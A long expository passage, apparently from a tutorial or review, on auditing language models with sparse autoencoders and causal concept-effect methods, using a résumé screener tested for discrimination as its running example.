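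Labels also tend to be too broad. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives the example of a latent that is active on "Tom", but only after "Hello". A description that only mentions "Tom" would get a perfect score, presumably because random snippets where the latent is inactive hardly ever contain the name. In an informal check, the researchers had language models turn descriptions into text-search patterns. About half the patterns matched their latents almost exactly, and the rest were too broad to varying degrees.

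A better test uses inactive examples that are harder to rule out. The protocol in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) takes the snippets for writing a label and the snippets for testing it from separate articles. It also includes up to 50 snippets in which the latent is inactive but a similar one is active. For the "unpaid work" latent, these might describe paid jobs at charities or unpaid internships at banks.

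Several latents may also share one description. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) proposes a simple correction, dividing the detection score by the number of latents with that description. If three latents have the label "unpaid work", a score of 0.9 falls to 0.3. The penalty is crude, but it flags labels that don't identify a single latent.

A label based on one kind of text can also be wrong for another. Ahsan and Wallace (2025), in *Can SAEs Reveal and Mitigate Racial Biases of LLMs in Healthcare?*, applied public SAEs for Google's Gemma-2 models to hospital discharge summaries. They began with the labels on Neuronpedia, a website that catalogues latents. One latent was labelled "references to vehicle maintenance and repairs", but in the summaries it was active on aortic valve replacements, mitral valve replacements and tube changes. Its strongest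 examples on Neuronpedia were about replacing parts, so the label was a reasonable guess for general text.

Ahsan and Wallace needed reliable labels because they went on to look for latents that predict a patient's race. They relabelled the latents using discharge summaries, giving the model each latent's ten strongest examples and ten inactive ones. The vehicle latent's new label was "medical procedures, interventions, or replacements, often involving valves or other devices". Another latent, previously labelled as being about highway development, was active on "bypass" and received a label about blood flow. They scored the new labels by detection, using 15 active examples from each third of the latent's activation range and an equal number of inactive ones.

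The vehicle latent probably responds to replacement in general, and each label describes the replacements common in one collection of texts. So an auditor of the résumé screener would have to test the labels on résumés, even if they had scored well on web pages.

### Cases that a latent misses

The detection test starts from snippets in which the latent is active. If the latent is inactive on some résumés that mention unpaid work, a small random sample of inactive snippets will seldom include them.

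*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) identifies a systematic cause of such gaps. When one concept is a special case of another, the latent for the narrow concept can activate in place of the latent for the broad one. The paper calls this feature absorption and traces it to the pressure towards sparsity.

Volunteer firefighting, for instance, is always volunteer work. Suppose the screener represents volunteer work along a direction p and firefighting along c, both of length one and at right angles. A résumé that mentions volunteer firefighting then has the activation p + c. In an SAE with the penalty λ‖z‖₁, there are two ways to rebuild it:

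- **One latent for each concept:** both latents take the value 1, and the penalty is 2λ.
- **Absorption:** the firefighting latent points along (p + c)/√2 and takes the value √2. It rebuilds the activation alone, and the penalty is about 1.41λ.

Both reconstructions are perfect, so training favours the one that activates fewer latents. The "volunteer work" latent is then zero for volunteer firefighters, though it still activates for other volunteers. Chanin and colleagues proved that absorption lowers the loss in a setting like this, and reproduced absorption in a simulation with four known features.

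The same problem occurs in real models. In an SAE for Gemma-2-2B, one latent was active on most tokens beginning with S, but not on "short", which had its own latent. Ablating the "short" latent strongly reduced the model's preference for S as the word's first letter. After the "starts with S" direction was removed from that latent, ablating it no longer had a significant effect, so the missing first-letter information had moved into the "short" latent.

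The test for absorption starts with tokens that a probe classified correctly but on which all the main latents for a letter were inactive. A token counts as a case of absorption if one other latent, pointing partly along the probe's direction, had by far the largest effect when ablated. The absorption rate is the number of these cases divided by the number of tokens the probe classified correctly. The rate was above zero in every SAE tested, including hundreds of public ones, and was higher in wider and sparser SAEs. It probably underestimates absorption, because it leaves out cases where the main latents are only weakened or where several other latents replace them together.

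Missed cases do the most damage in an audit. Suppose 100 résumés mention a women's organisation, but 30 of those organisations are sports teams that a "women's sports" latent has absorbed, so the "women's organisation" latent doesn't fire on them. Ablating the "women's organisation" latent won't change how the screener treats those 30 résumés. If the screener penalises women's sports in particular, the auditor will find little or no effect and may clear the screener.

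An auditor who can name the concept can compare the latent with a probe or with yes/no answers. If the concept is unclear, the auditor can use a test from *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) that needs no label. The auditor gives a language model 15 snippets that activate the latent, asks it for ten new texts of the same kind, and counts how many activate the latent. In the paper, 82 of the 1,347 latents with interpretability scores of at least 0.9 activated on half the new texts or fewer, and 23 on a fifth or fewer.

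People compared the new texts with the originals without knowing which were which. They rated 79% of the texts that had failed to activate a latent as indistinguishable from its real examples, and gave 83% of genuine examples the same rating, so the quality of the new texts does not explain the failures. The share of poor latents was small, about 6%, but Tian and colleagues had to exclude almost four-fifths of their sample because those latents were too rare or did not activate on shortened versions of their own examples. Average sensitivity also fell as SAEs got wider.

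Researchers have proposed training changes to reduce absorption. Matryoshka SAEs train nested groups of latents, so that a small group must reconstruct the activation without the rest. *C²R* (2026) argues that this nesting worsens reconstruction, and proposes a direct penalty on redundant latent activity. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) evaluated several SAE designs that impose a hierarchy, using images instead of text. Absorption still damaged the hierarchies, sometimes in a softer form where a strong narrow latent gradually weakens the broad one. Auditors should therefore test coverage even in newer SAE designs.

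### Whether another training run finds the same latent

A "seed" determines the random numbers that SAE training starts from. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) compared SAEs that differed only in their seed. SAEs with about 131,000 latents, trained on one layer of Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of their latents across seeds. Paulo and Belrose concluded that an SAE usefully divides up activations but does not give a complete list of the features the model uses.

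Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, measured the stability of individual latents. They trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019, and compared the latents of one SAE with those of the other 95. A latent's stability is the fraction of those 95 SAEs in which it reappears, meaning that some latent there points in nearly the same direction (a cosine similarity of at least 0.7). A latent that reappears in 76 of them has a stability of 0.8. The average was about 0.75, with many latents reappearing in nearly every SAE and a smaller group in almost none. This looks much better than 30%, but the model was smaller and each SAE had only about 16,000 latents.

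The unstable latents mostly responded to surface details such as word fragments, capital letters and punctuation. Removing them harmed the reconstruction and the model's predictions much less than removing stable latents, even when Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable latents to make up for their lower activity. But the unstable latents were not pure noise, since they covered much the same region of the activation space across seeds. Each run divided that region up differently, just as many different pairs of directions can cover the same plane.

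This instability mainly makes replication harder. If one team reports that a certain latent predicts rejection, a second team that trains its own SAE may have no such latent to test. The first team can publish its SAE, or turn the finding into a yes/no question that anyone can answer for each résumé. It can also train a few more SAEs and report how often the latent reappears.

Gerasimov and colleagues built a more stable SAE by pooling the latents from several runs, removing duplicates and keeping those that reappeared most often. After brief further training, it reconstructed activations about as well as an ordinary SAE, but the method requires training several SAEs first.

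Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Aligned Training*, propose a change that requires only one run. Ordinary training allows a latent's encoder and decoder directions to drift apart. Aligned training forces their product to equal one. For a latent with decoder direction d and a freely trained list of numbers a, the encoder direction is

e = a + d(1 − a · d)/‖d‖².

If d = (0.6, 0.8) and a = (1, 0), then a · d = 0.6 and e = (1, 0) + 0.4 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.24, 0.32). The product e · d is 0.744 + 0.256 = 1, as required.

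In tests on Pythia 160M and Gemma 2 2B, the method made SAEs more consistent across seeds and improved their reconstructions. It also nearly eliminated dead latents, which are never active and made up about 20% of some ordinary SAEs. Whether it works on much larger models is unknown. Alignment can't replace testing labels, because its correlation with interpretability scores in ordinary SAEs was only 0.32.

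Brzozowski and Chung report that archetypal SAEs, an earlier remedy, seemed stable only because the runs shared a starting point. A fair test of stability also has to vary the starting point.

### Comparing with random baselines

Good scores on these checks are weaker evidence if an SAE that has learned little can also score well. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on language models with random weights. In many settings, the labels scored about as well as labels for trained models. Méloux and colleagues' warning about random networks therefore also applies to the detection score.

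In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the trained language model and randomised part of the SAE instead. They fixed the decoder directions at random values in one baseline, fixed the encoder directions at random values in another, and let the decoder directions move only slightly from their random start in a third. The baselines came close to fully trained SAEs on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90) and on detecting known concepts (0.69 against 0.72). They did as well as the trained SAEs at editing facts in the model (0.73 against 0.72).

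Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial activations from 3,200 known directions, some much rarer than others. Four SAE designs each accounted for about 71% of the variation, but three recovered only 7 to 9% of the true directions, and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. All four found mainly the most common directions. This is a concern for auditors because a proxy such as the name of one small college may appear in very few résumés.

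These results are evidence against the claim that SAEs find a model's own units of computation, but weaker evidence against using a latent to measure text. A latent with a random decoder direction may still be active on résumés that mention unpaid work, and a good detection score on new résumés shows that it is. To draw conclusions about the screener, an analyst has to report the baseline score alongside the real one and then test what the latent does.

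### Whether the model uses the latent

*From Correlation to Cause* (Munigety, 2026) proposes five stages for this kind of study: state in advance what would count as a finding, extract candidate features, test them by intervention, repeat the tests under different conditions, and measure error rates in use. Munigety tried all five on GPT-2 small with sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a book to", which the model should complete with "Mary".

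An SAE trained on these sentences had at least one latent for each of 16 names, strongly active when that name was the right answer and weakly active when it was the wrong one. Munigety ablated ten of these latents one at a time. On sentences where the latent's own name was the answer, the model's preference for the right name fell by an average of 0.67, from a baseline of about 3.7. On other sentences, it hardly changed. With fifteen latents ablated at once, the model was still right 98% of the time, so it must have had other ways to get the answer. An auditor who sees only a small effect from ablating one latent therefore can't conclude that the screener doesn't use the concept.

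Selectivity here is a latent's average activity when its name is the right answer, divided by its activity when the name is the wrong one. The most selective latents often did not have the largest effects.

| Name | Selectivity | Fall in preference after ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Sid | 321.5 | 0.34 |
| Eve | 165.2 | 0.30 |
| Adam | 80.2 | 0.52 |
| Jane | 18.8 | 1.16 |
| Tom | 10.4 | 1.01 |
| Mary | 8.8 | 0.97 |

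Across all ten latents the correlation was −0.56, which is not statistically significant at the usual 5% level with so few latents. A ratio can also become very large just because its denominator is close to zero. The result therefore does not establish that selective latents matter less in general, but an analyst who ranked these ten by selectivity would have put three of the weakest first.

Munigety then reworded the sentences ("it was John who handed a book to"). The latents were nearly as active as before, but the average effect of ablating one fell from 0.89 to 0.42. So a latent may still be a good detector on new data even when its effect on the output has changed.

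In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) tested whether a latent's influence has the same direction from one text to the next. They replaced an activation in Gemma-2-2B with the SAE's reconstruction, ran the model with and without one latent, and recorded how the scores of all possible next tokens changed. Using the reconstruction in both runs keeps the SAE's errors out of the comparison. They repeated this on up to 64 texts per latent and averaged the similarity between every pair of changes. The average is 1 if all the changes point the same way.

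Suppose a screener answers yes or no, and ablating the "unpaid work" latent lowers the score for "yes" on two résumés and raises it on a third. The effects on the first two résumés have a similarity of 1, and each has a similarity of −1 with the effect on the third, so the average is −0.33. The latent affects the score on all three résumés, but "unpaid work helps" would be a wrong summary because the direction of the effect varies.

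Hoang and colleagues found that very few latents had consistent effects. Among 10,632 latents linked to facts about which country a city is in, only 25 had a single consistent direction. Between 14% and 36%, depending on the type of SAE, had effects that varied within a few directions. Of 239 latents that were active throughout tasks such as copying a word or applying a rule from the prompt, only three had a consistent direction. A latent that helps with copying must raise the score of "apple" in one text and "car" in another, so its effect cannot have one direction. These latents could still be essential. In one task, ablating nine of them together cut accuracy from 100% to 18.4%, while ablating nine similarly active latents left it at 93.6% on average.

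These results come from one layer of one small model, and many latents had too little data to classify. A yes/no screener's output can also vary in fewer ways than that of a model choosing among all possible words. But an effect could still change sign from one résumé to another, which is a good reason to look at individual résumés before averaging, as studies of concept effects do.

### Readable labels and steering

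An analyst could use labels to choose which latents to steer if the most readable latents were also the best for steering. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, using 90 SAEs for three language models. They scored each SAE's labels with a judge model, much as in the detection test, and its steering with AxBench, the benchmark on which SAEs had performed worse than simpler methods.

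Ranking the SAEs by how readable their latents were and by how well they worked for steering gave two orders that agreed only weakly, with a Kendall's tau of 0.298. Kendall's tau is the share of pairs that both rankings put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. Ignoring ties, the SAE with the more readable latents was better for steering in about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% expected by chance.

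Wang and colleagues then selected latents by how much amplifying them changed the model's confidence in its next token. This improved steering scores by about 52% over the best earlier selection method. Among the selected latents, readability was no longer linked to steering performance. Paulo and colleagues had found a latent that illustrates why. Amplifying it makes the model write words related to reputation, but no simple description covers the texts that activate it, and its detection score is only 0.6. Discarding latents with poor labels would remove this one, even though it is useful for steering.

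### Which checks a task needs

A researcher who studies how résumés affect human recruiters doesn't need to test whether the screener uses the latent, because the screener plays no part in the question. Label and coverage still matter, since a latent that misses half the résumés about unpaid work puts them in the comparison group and distorts the estimated effect. A fairness auditor most needs to check coverage and use, because a failure of either can make a discriminatory screener look fair. An engineer who wants to change the screener's behaviour can accept a vague label but needs the latent to have a consistent effect across résumés. Anyone preparing for next year's applicants needs to retest both the label and the effect on new résumés, since either can change without the other.

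## Measuring how much a concept changes a model's output

Ablating a latent changes something inside the screener, but an employer more often wants to know what would happen if the résumé itself changed, for example if it listed a degree. The concept effect measures this as the average change in a model's output when one concept in the input changes and the rest stays fixed.

### Concept effect and correlation

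Let f(X) be the model's output on a text X, and let C be a concept. The effect of changing C from c to c′ is

E[f(X) | do(C = c′)] − E[f(X) | do(C = c)].

E stands for the average, and do(C = c) means that someone sets the concept to c, instead of choosing texts where it already has that value. The individual effect is the model's output on the changed version of a text minus its output on the original.

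A cheaper calculation leaves out the "do":

E[f(X) | C = c′] − E[f(X) | C = c].

CONEXP, short for conditional expectation, groups existing texts by the concept and compares the model's average output on each group. Its estimate can be badly wrong when concepts occur together, as good food and good service do in restaurant reviews. Suppose we have 100 invented reviews, and a model predicts each review's star rating by starting at 2, then adding 2 for good food and 1 for good service.

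| Food | Service | Reviews | Predicted stars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Good | 40 | 5 |
| Good | Bad | 10 | 4 |
| Bad | Good | 10 | 3 |
| Bad | Bad | 40 | 2 |

Changing service from bad to good always adds one star, so the concept effect is 1. But reviews with good service average (40 × 5 + 10 × 3)/50 = 4.6 stars and reviews with bad service average (10 × 4 + 40 × 2)/50 = 2.4, a difference of 2.2. The extra 1.2 stars come from the food, so a model that ignored service would still show a gap of 1.2.

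The analyst must also decide which other concepts to hold fixed, because one concept may influence another. For example, a better education can lead to better jobs. To measure the total effect of education, the analyst should let job history change with it. To measure only the direct effect, the analyst should hold job history fixed. In both cases, family wealth stays fixed because it may influence both education and job history. The analyst therefore needs a causal graph, a diagram of which concepts influence which.

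### Editing the text

For *CEBaB*, Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) paid crowdworkers to edit 2,299 restaurant reviews from OpenTable, making one aspect (food, service, ambiance or noise) positive, negative or unmentioned while leaving everything else alone. For example, if a review praised the lobster but complained about a rude waiter, a worker might make the waiter friendly. This produced 15,089 texts in total. Five workers then labelled the aspects of each text and gave it one to five stars. For 99% of the edits, the majority label matched the intended change.

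People rated both versions of each review, so the data shows how an edit affects human raters as well as a model. The model is BERT, a 2018 Google language model that Abraham and colleagues fine-tuned to predict the star rating. The table gives the average change in star rating when an aspect goes from negative to positive.

| Aspect | Human raters | BERT |
|---|---|---|
| Food | 1.84 | 1.90 |
| Service | 0.98 | 1.42 |
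| Ambiance | 0.93 | 1.27 |
| Noise | 0.72 | 0.75 |

Abraham and colleagues conclude that the model captured the real effects. The effects do rank in the same order for BERT and the raters, but service changed BERT's output about 45% more than it changed the raters' scores, and ambiance changed it 37% more.

They then used the measured changes to score explanation methods. Each method had to predict how the model's output would change if a given aspect of a given review changed. A simple baseline called matching did best overall. It finds a different real review with the desired combination of aspects and subtracts the model's output on the original review from its output on that one. Two other methods tied with matching on some measures, but no method beat it, including those that used the model's weights.

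In *Faithful Explanations of Black-box NLP Models Using LLM-generated Counterfactuals*, Gat, Calderon and colleagues (2023) used a language model to do the editing. They prompted it to change one concept and told it which confounders to hold fixed. On the CEBaB reviews, these edits gave better explanations than matching. They also trained a matching method on such edits, and this method ran up to 1,000 times faster than generating new text. Averaging over several matches or edits improved every method they tested.

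They also proposed a minimum standard called order-faithfulness, which requires an explanation to rank one concept above another only if the first has a larger true effect. They proved that explanations built from approximate counterfactuals meet this standard, while any method that only uses observed data can fail it. The proof of the second claim adds a hidden confounder that reverses the order of two true effects but leaves the observed texts unchanged, so the method gives the same ranking in both cases and must be wrong in one. But the guarantee for counterfactuals requires the edited texts to produce the right prediction on average, and only testing can show whether a particular language model writes such edits.

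These 2022 and 2023 results are out of date. They come from older models tested on short restaurant reviews, and a newer benchmark ranks edits and matching in the opposite order.

### LIBERTy and the methods that now lead

If the correct answer is a human edit, a method can score well by imitating how people edit. Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERTy*, avoided this by generating both versions of each text from a known causal process:

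1. A program draws a value for each concept, such as gender, education or work experience, using a causal graph and random noise.
2. OpenAI's GPT-4o writes a text from those values, together with an invented persona and a template based on real writing. Its random sampling is switched off.
3. The program changes one concept, keeps the noise, persona and template, and recalculates every concept that depends on the changed one. GPT-4o then writes the second version.

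In the hiring data, changing an applicant's gender can therefore also change the education and work experience in the text. This dataset has 998 pairs of personal statements, and the model being explained rates each applicant on a scale that includes "weak", "qualified" and "outstanding". The other two datasets concern violence against nurses and the diagnosis of illness from forum posts. Toker and colleagues tested the methods on three small models fine-tuned for the task, and on Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-4o.

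| Method | Error (0 is perfect) | Correct ordering (1 is perfect) |
|---|---|---|
| Matching with a model fine-tuned on the task | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| Matching on predicted concept probabilities | 0.44 | 0.69 |
| Matching on predicted concept values | 0.45 | 0.69 |
| Matching on general sentence embeddings | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| Edits by a language model | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| Erasing the concept from the representation (illness data only) | 0.65 | 0.46 |

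The best-performing method fine-tunes a small model to predict the label, then compares the model's activations to find similar texts. To estimate how a degree would change the score of an applicant without one, it finds the most similar applicant who has a degree and compares the two scores. Estimates based on a language model's edits of the text ranked the effects about as well as guessing would.

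Toker and colleagues explain that an editing model predicts what else should change along with the concept, whereas matching retrieves texts produced by the process that generated the data. Matching therefore suits an analyst who wants the total effect in a given population and has many texts from it. But an employer who wants to know how adding one line to a résumé changes the score has to edit the résumé, because any matched applicant will differ in other ways.

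Even the best method, fine-tuned matching, was much less accurate for the strongest model. Its error was 0.16 for DeBERTa-v3, a small model, but 0.48 for GPT-4o. On the hiring data, work experience, education and race had the largest effects on GPT-4o. Fine-tuned matching gave a top three with age in place of race, and the language model's edits gave one with socioeconomic status in place of race, so an auditor relying on either list would have overlooked race.

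Toker and colleagues also measured each model's sensitivity to a concept by adding up the absolute changes in its class probabilities. For race in the hiring data, GPT-4o scored 0.42, compared with 0.64 for the process that generated the labels. For age, it scored 0.36, compared with 0.91. They attribute this low sensitivity to the training that developers add to reduce bias. This can't be the whole explanation, because in the workplace violence data GPT-4o was more sensitive to race than the generating process was (0.72 against 0.48). These scores also include effects that pass through education and work experience. In paired tests for discrimination, which the next section covers, researchers try to hold those fixed.

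The texts are synthetic, and the models being explained date from 2024 or earlier. The ranking might change for current models. A better editor might narrow the gap, but its edits would still rely on a guess about how strongly one concept influences another.

### Changing the representation

In 2020, language models could not rewrite text reliably enough for this work. Feder, Oved and colleagues (2020), in *CausaLM*, changed the representation instead. They gave BERT extra training with the loss

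L = L_language + L_control − λL_treated.

L_language is BERT's error on its usual training tasks, such as filling in missing words. L_control is the error of a small classifier that predicts a concept training should preserve in BERT's representations, and L_treated is the error of one that predicts the concept training should remove. Because L_treated has a minus sign, minimizing the loss trains BERT to make that concept harder to predict. λ is the weight on L_treated.

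Feder and colleagues then trained one classifier on the original BERT and another on the altered BERT, and compared their outputs on the same texts. The effect for each text is the sum of the absolute differences between the two classifiers' probabilities. If the first classifier outputs (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) for three classes and the second outputs (0.5, 0.1, 0.4), the effect is 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.6.

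CausaLM tests its method against real counterfactual texts, made by deleting the adjectives from reviews and by swapping names and pronouns in template sentences about people's moods. The true effect of adjectives on predicted sentiment was 0.397, while CausaLM estimated 0.385 and CONEXP 0.01. For gender and predicted mood, the true effect was 0.086 and CausaLM estimated 0.125. A method that erased gender without protecting other concepts estimated 0.313, presumably because it also removed useful information.

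CONEXP's estimate for adjectives is low partly because of how Feder and colleagues define the effect. They add up absolute changes text by text, so a shift towards "positive" on one review and a shift towards "negative" on another both count. CONEXP averages before taking the absolute value, so the two shifts cancel. Because Feder and colleagues use absolute changes, any difference between the two classifiers also counts as an effect. This may be why CausaLM overestimated the near-zero effect of race (0.046 against a true effect of 0.014).

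CausaLM assumes that the analyst has chosen the right concepts to protect and that the altered model otherwise works like the original. It requires access to the model's training, which the customer of a commercial screener won't have. It also estimates only the effect of removing a concept, so it can't compare good service with bad. On the CEBaB reviews it did worse than matching, and a later erasure method came last in LIBERTy. As a way to measure concept effects, CausaLM is now mainly of historical interest.

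### Tracing the effect through components

*Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) uses a method borrowed from medicine to investigate which parts of a model carry an effect. A drug may act on a disease directly, but it may also cause headaches that lead patients to take aspirin, which affects the disease too. The aspirin is then a mediator of the drug's effect. In a language model, the mediator can be a neuron or an attention head, which controls how much the model draws on each earlier word.

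They gave GPT-2 sentences such as "The nurse said that" and divided the probability of "he" as the next word by the probability of "she". For the nurse, this was 3.1%/22.4%, or about 0.14. After they replaced "nurse" with "man", it was 31.5%/2.4%, or about 13.1. They then defined three effects, each as a proportional change in this ratio:

- **Total effect:** replace "nurse" with "man" and let the whole model respond. Here it is 13.1/0.14 − 1, or about 93.
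- **Direct effect:** replace the word, but hold the chosen component at the value it had for "nurse".
- **Indirect effect:** keep the word "nurse", but give the component the value it would have had for "man".

The main dataset combined 17 sentence templates with 169 professions. In the small version of GPT-2, changing 4% of the neurons had as much effect as changing all of them. On a second dataset, which tests whom a pronoun refers to, changing 10 of the 144 attention heads matched the effect of changing all 144.

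When Vig and colleagues changed neurons one at a time, the effects summed to 4.0, but changing all of them together had an effect of 112.3. A search that tests components individually can therefore miss most of an effect. For the same reason, Munigety's finding that ablating name latents left the model's answers nearly intact may not mean that those latents have little effect.

The total effect reflects more than bias. If an unbiased model gave "he" and "she" equal probability after "nurse", a ratio of 1, and a ratio of 13.1 after "man", its total effect would be about 12 because a man is usually referred to as "he". Replacing "nurse" with "man" also removes the profession. The study's lasting contribution is its method of separating direct from indirect effects, since its findings about particular heads and neurons concern an old model.

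The output here is a single pronoun, but a screener might write a paragraph of reasons. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) proposes a measure that suits longer answers. It totals the probability of words that express a concept, such as "cannot" for refusal, and adds up the changes in that total over several positions in the output.

### Whether an intervention reveals the model's reasoning

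If changing a component changes the output as expected, that alone does not show that the model reasons in a certain way. The usual formal test is causal abstraction. The researcher writes down a simple algorithm and matches each of its steps to a part of the network. The algorithm passes if changing a step always has the same result as changing the matching part of the network. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) reviews a formal version of this idea, the "exact transformation", which specifies when two causal models are compatible descriptions of the same thing.

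Passing the test doesn't single out one algorithm. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) raised this objection and urged researchers to reconsider whether an explanation has to be unique. A small invented screener shows the problem. It stores three yes/no values (experience, degree and reference) and answers "interview" only if all three are yes. Two researchers describe it differently:

- **Account 1:** the screener first decides whether the applicant is qualified, from experience and degree, and then checks the reference.
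- **Account 2:** the screener first decides whether the applicant's credentials are sound, from degree and reference, and then checks experience.

To test account 1, the first researcher copies the experience and degree values from another résumé into the screener. To test account 2, the second researcher copies the degree and reference values. In both tests, the output changes exactly as the account predicts every time, even though the accounts disagree about the intermediate judgement and the screener makes neither of the judgements they describe.

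The output depends on experience, degree and reference in the same way under both accounts, so the concept effects an audit measures are also the same. The objection applies to claims about the steps in between, such as "the screener first decides whether the applicant is qualified".

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) argues that the test becomes uninformative if researchers may use any mapping between steps and parts of the network, however complicated. Researchers can restrict the mapping, for example to directions in activation space, but then they are assuming that the model stores its concepts that way. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) treats causal abstraction as necessary but not sufficient for a valid interpretation. It also objects that the test is all-or-nothing, although an explanation can be partly right.

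### When a finding holds on new data

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, argue that researchers often claim more than their evidence supports. They sort claims with the causal hierarchy of the computer scientist Judea Pearl. For the screener, its three levels would be:

- **Association:** a probe can read "has a degree" from the activations.
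- **Intervention:** ablating the "degree" direction lowers the share of interviews across 1,000 résumés.
- **Counterfactual:** this particular applicant would have got an interview if the screener had registered a degree.

Evidence at one level does not establish a claim at a higher level. For example, if the ablation reduces the group's total number of interviews by ten, ten applicants may have lost theirs, or thirty may have lost theirs while twenty others gained one.

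Rerunning the screener on one applicant's résumé shows how a specific edit changes the output for that résumé. But the "degree" direction may also carry information about age or writing style, so the edit may change more than whether the model registers a degree. Joshi and colleagues make a similar point about steering. They note that a direction that reliably changes the output can be used to control the model, but this does not establish that it is the variable the model itself uses. A successful intervention also does not show that a component is necessary, because the model may have other ways to reach the same answer.

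The argument about new data concerns identifiability, meaning whether the evidence rules out the alternatives. Suppose every test résumé with a degree is also written in formal prose. A direction for "degree" and a direction for "formal prose" would then pass the same tests, but they would give different results if applicants without degrees started using writing assistants next year. To distinguish the two directions, the analyst needs résumés in which degrees and formal prose vary separately, rather than more résumés of the same kind.

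Joshi and colleagues cite sparse shift autoencoders as a method designed around this requirement. These autoencoders train on pairs of texts that differ in an unknown number of concepts. If the pairs vary enough, the method provably recovers the concepts that change, but not their order or scale. It can't separate sentiment from topic, for example, if the two always change together in the pairs.

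Joshi and colleagues annotated 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers to see how common overclaiming is. Roughly half could be read as stronger than the evidence allowed. This figure depends on a strict reading of ordinary verbs. For example, they count "encodes" as a word that can imply a counterfactual claim. They attribute the mismatch between claims and evidence to the field's unsettled vocabulary rather than to unreliable findings.

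The main alternative is the pragmatic approach that Google DeepMind's interpretability team adopted in 2025, which is to judge a method by how well it performs on well-chosen tasks. Joshi and colleagues respond that success on a test task is weak evidence about other data unless the test rules out explanations that would fail there. They are right, but their guarantees too depend on assumptions about how concepts vary, which an analyst may not be able to check for next year's applicants. Testing on résumés from a different year or employer is useful on either view. Without such a test, an auditor should limit the claim to the intervention and texts tested, for example "ablating this direction lowered the interview rate from 40% to 31% on these 1,000 résumés".

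## Testing whether a model's decisions depend on a protected attribute

To test a screening model for discrimination, an auditor compares its decisions when the protected attribute changes and the applicant's qualifications stay the same. The auditor can change the attribute by editing the application or by steering the model's activations along the direction that represents it.

### Testing from outside the model

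Gao, Jiang and Yan decided in advance to vary only the applicants' names. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automated the choice of what to vary as well as the testing. They were looking for influences that a model does not disclose in its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before its answer. Their procedure needs only a set of applications and the ability to query the model:

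1. A program sorts the applications into ten groups of similar texts and picks three from each. A language model reads these 30 and lists concepts that might sway a biased decision-maker, with instructions for adding each concept to a text and removing it. It does not see any of the tested model's decisions.
2. A second language model edits each application into a counterfactual pair, two versions that differ, as far as possible, in one concept only.
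3. A judge model rates up to 100 pairs per concept. The procedure discards the concept unless at least 75% of the pairs isolate it well.
4. The tested model decides on the original applications. If its chain of thought cites a concept as a reason in more than 30% of a sample of these, the procedure drops the concept without testing it.
5. The tested model decides on both versions of each pair, in growing batches, and a statistical test checks whether the changed decisions favour one version.
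6. The procedure drops the concept if the chain of thought cites it in more than 30% of the pairs where the decision changed.

Step 3 removed 235 of 556 concepts, including 167 of the 257 for hiring. For example, edits meant to vary a school's prestige sometimes replaced a Harvard bachelor's degree with a two-year community college degree, which also changed the level of qualification. An attempt to vary age failed completely because the edits also changed the applicant's work experience. This is a serious limitation because age is one of the attributes at issue in the Workday case.

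### Counting the decisions that flip

Most pairs get the same decision for both versions, and these say nothing about which version the model prefers. McNemar's test uses only the pairs where the decision differs. If b pairs flip in one direction and c in the other, the statistic is

(b − c)² / (b + c).

Some flips happen by chance, because language models usually choose their words partly at random. Chance flips should occur about equally often in each direction, so a large imbalance is evidence that the concept affects the model's decisions.

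Suppose an auditor tests a résumé screener on 1,000 pairs of résumés that are identical except that one has a man's name and the other a woman's. In 60 pairs the screener selects only the woman for interview, and in 30 it selects only the man. The effect is (60 − 30)/1,000, or 3 percentage points in favour of women. McNemar's test statistic is 30²/90 = 10, so if the name had no influence, an imbalance at least this large would occur about 16 times in 10,000 (p ≈ 0.0016).

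The gender result is less convincing once we count the other tests. If an auditor tests 40 concepts that have no influence and treats any p-value below 0.05 as a finding, we should expect two false findings on average. The Bonferroni correction, which Arcuschin and colleagues use, divides the threshold by the number of concepts. Here the threshold becomes 0.05/40 = 0.00125, and the gender result is no longer significant. One more flip in favour of women would have given a statistic of 10.6 and a p-value just under the corrected threshold.

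A result that misses the corrected threshold therefore does not show that the screener ignores gender. The size of the effect alone also doesn't determine whether a result passes. With 40 flips one way and 10 the other, the effect would still be 3 points, but the statistic would be 18, which passes easily. An auditor with a legal or ethical reason to test gender should plan that test in advance and keep it separate from the search through other concepts. The original example is a clear finding at the ordinary threshold of 0.05 for a single planned test.

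Testing after every batch creates a similar problem, because each look at the data is another chance of a false finding. Arcuschin and colleagues therefore use a much stricter threshold early on. After a fraction t of the data, it is

2(1 − Φ(z/√t)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and z is the cut-off that corresponds to the final threshold. For a final threshold of 0.00125, z is about 3.23. Halfway through the data, the p-value would have to be below about 0.000005. The procedure also abandons a concept when a simulation gives it less than a 1% chance of reaching significance. These rules cut the number of pairs tested per concept by about 40% and the total cost by about a third, to roughly $5,000 for all the main experiments.

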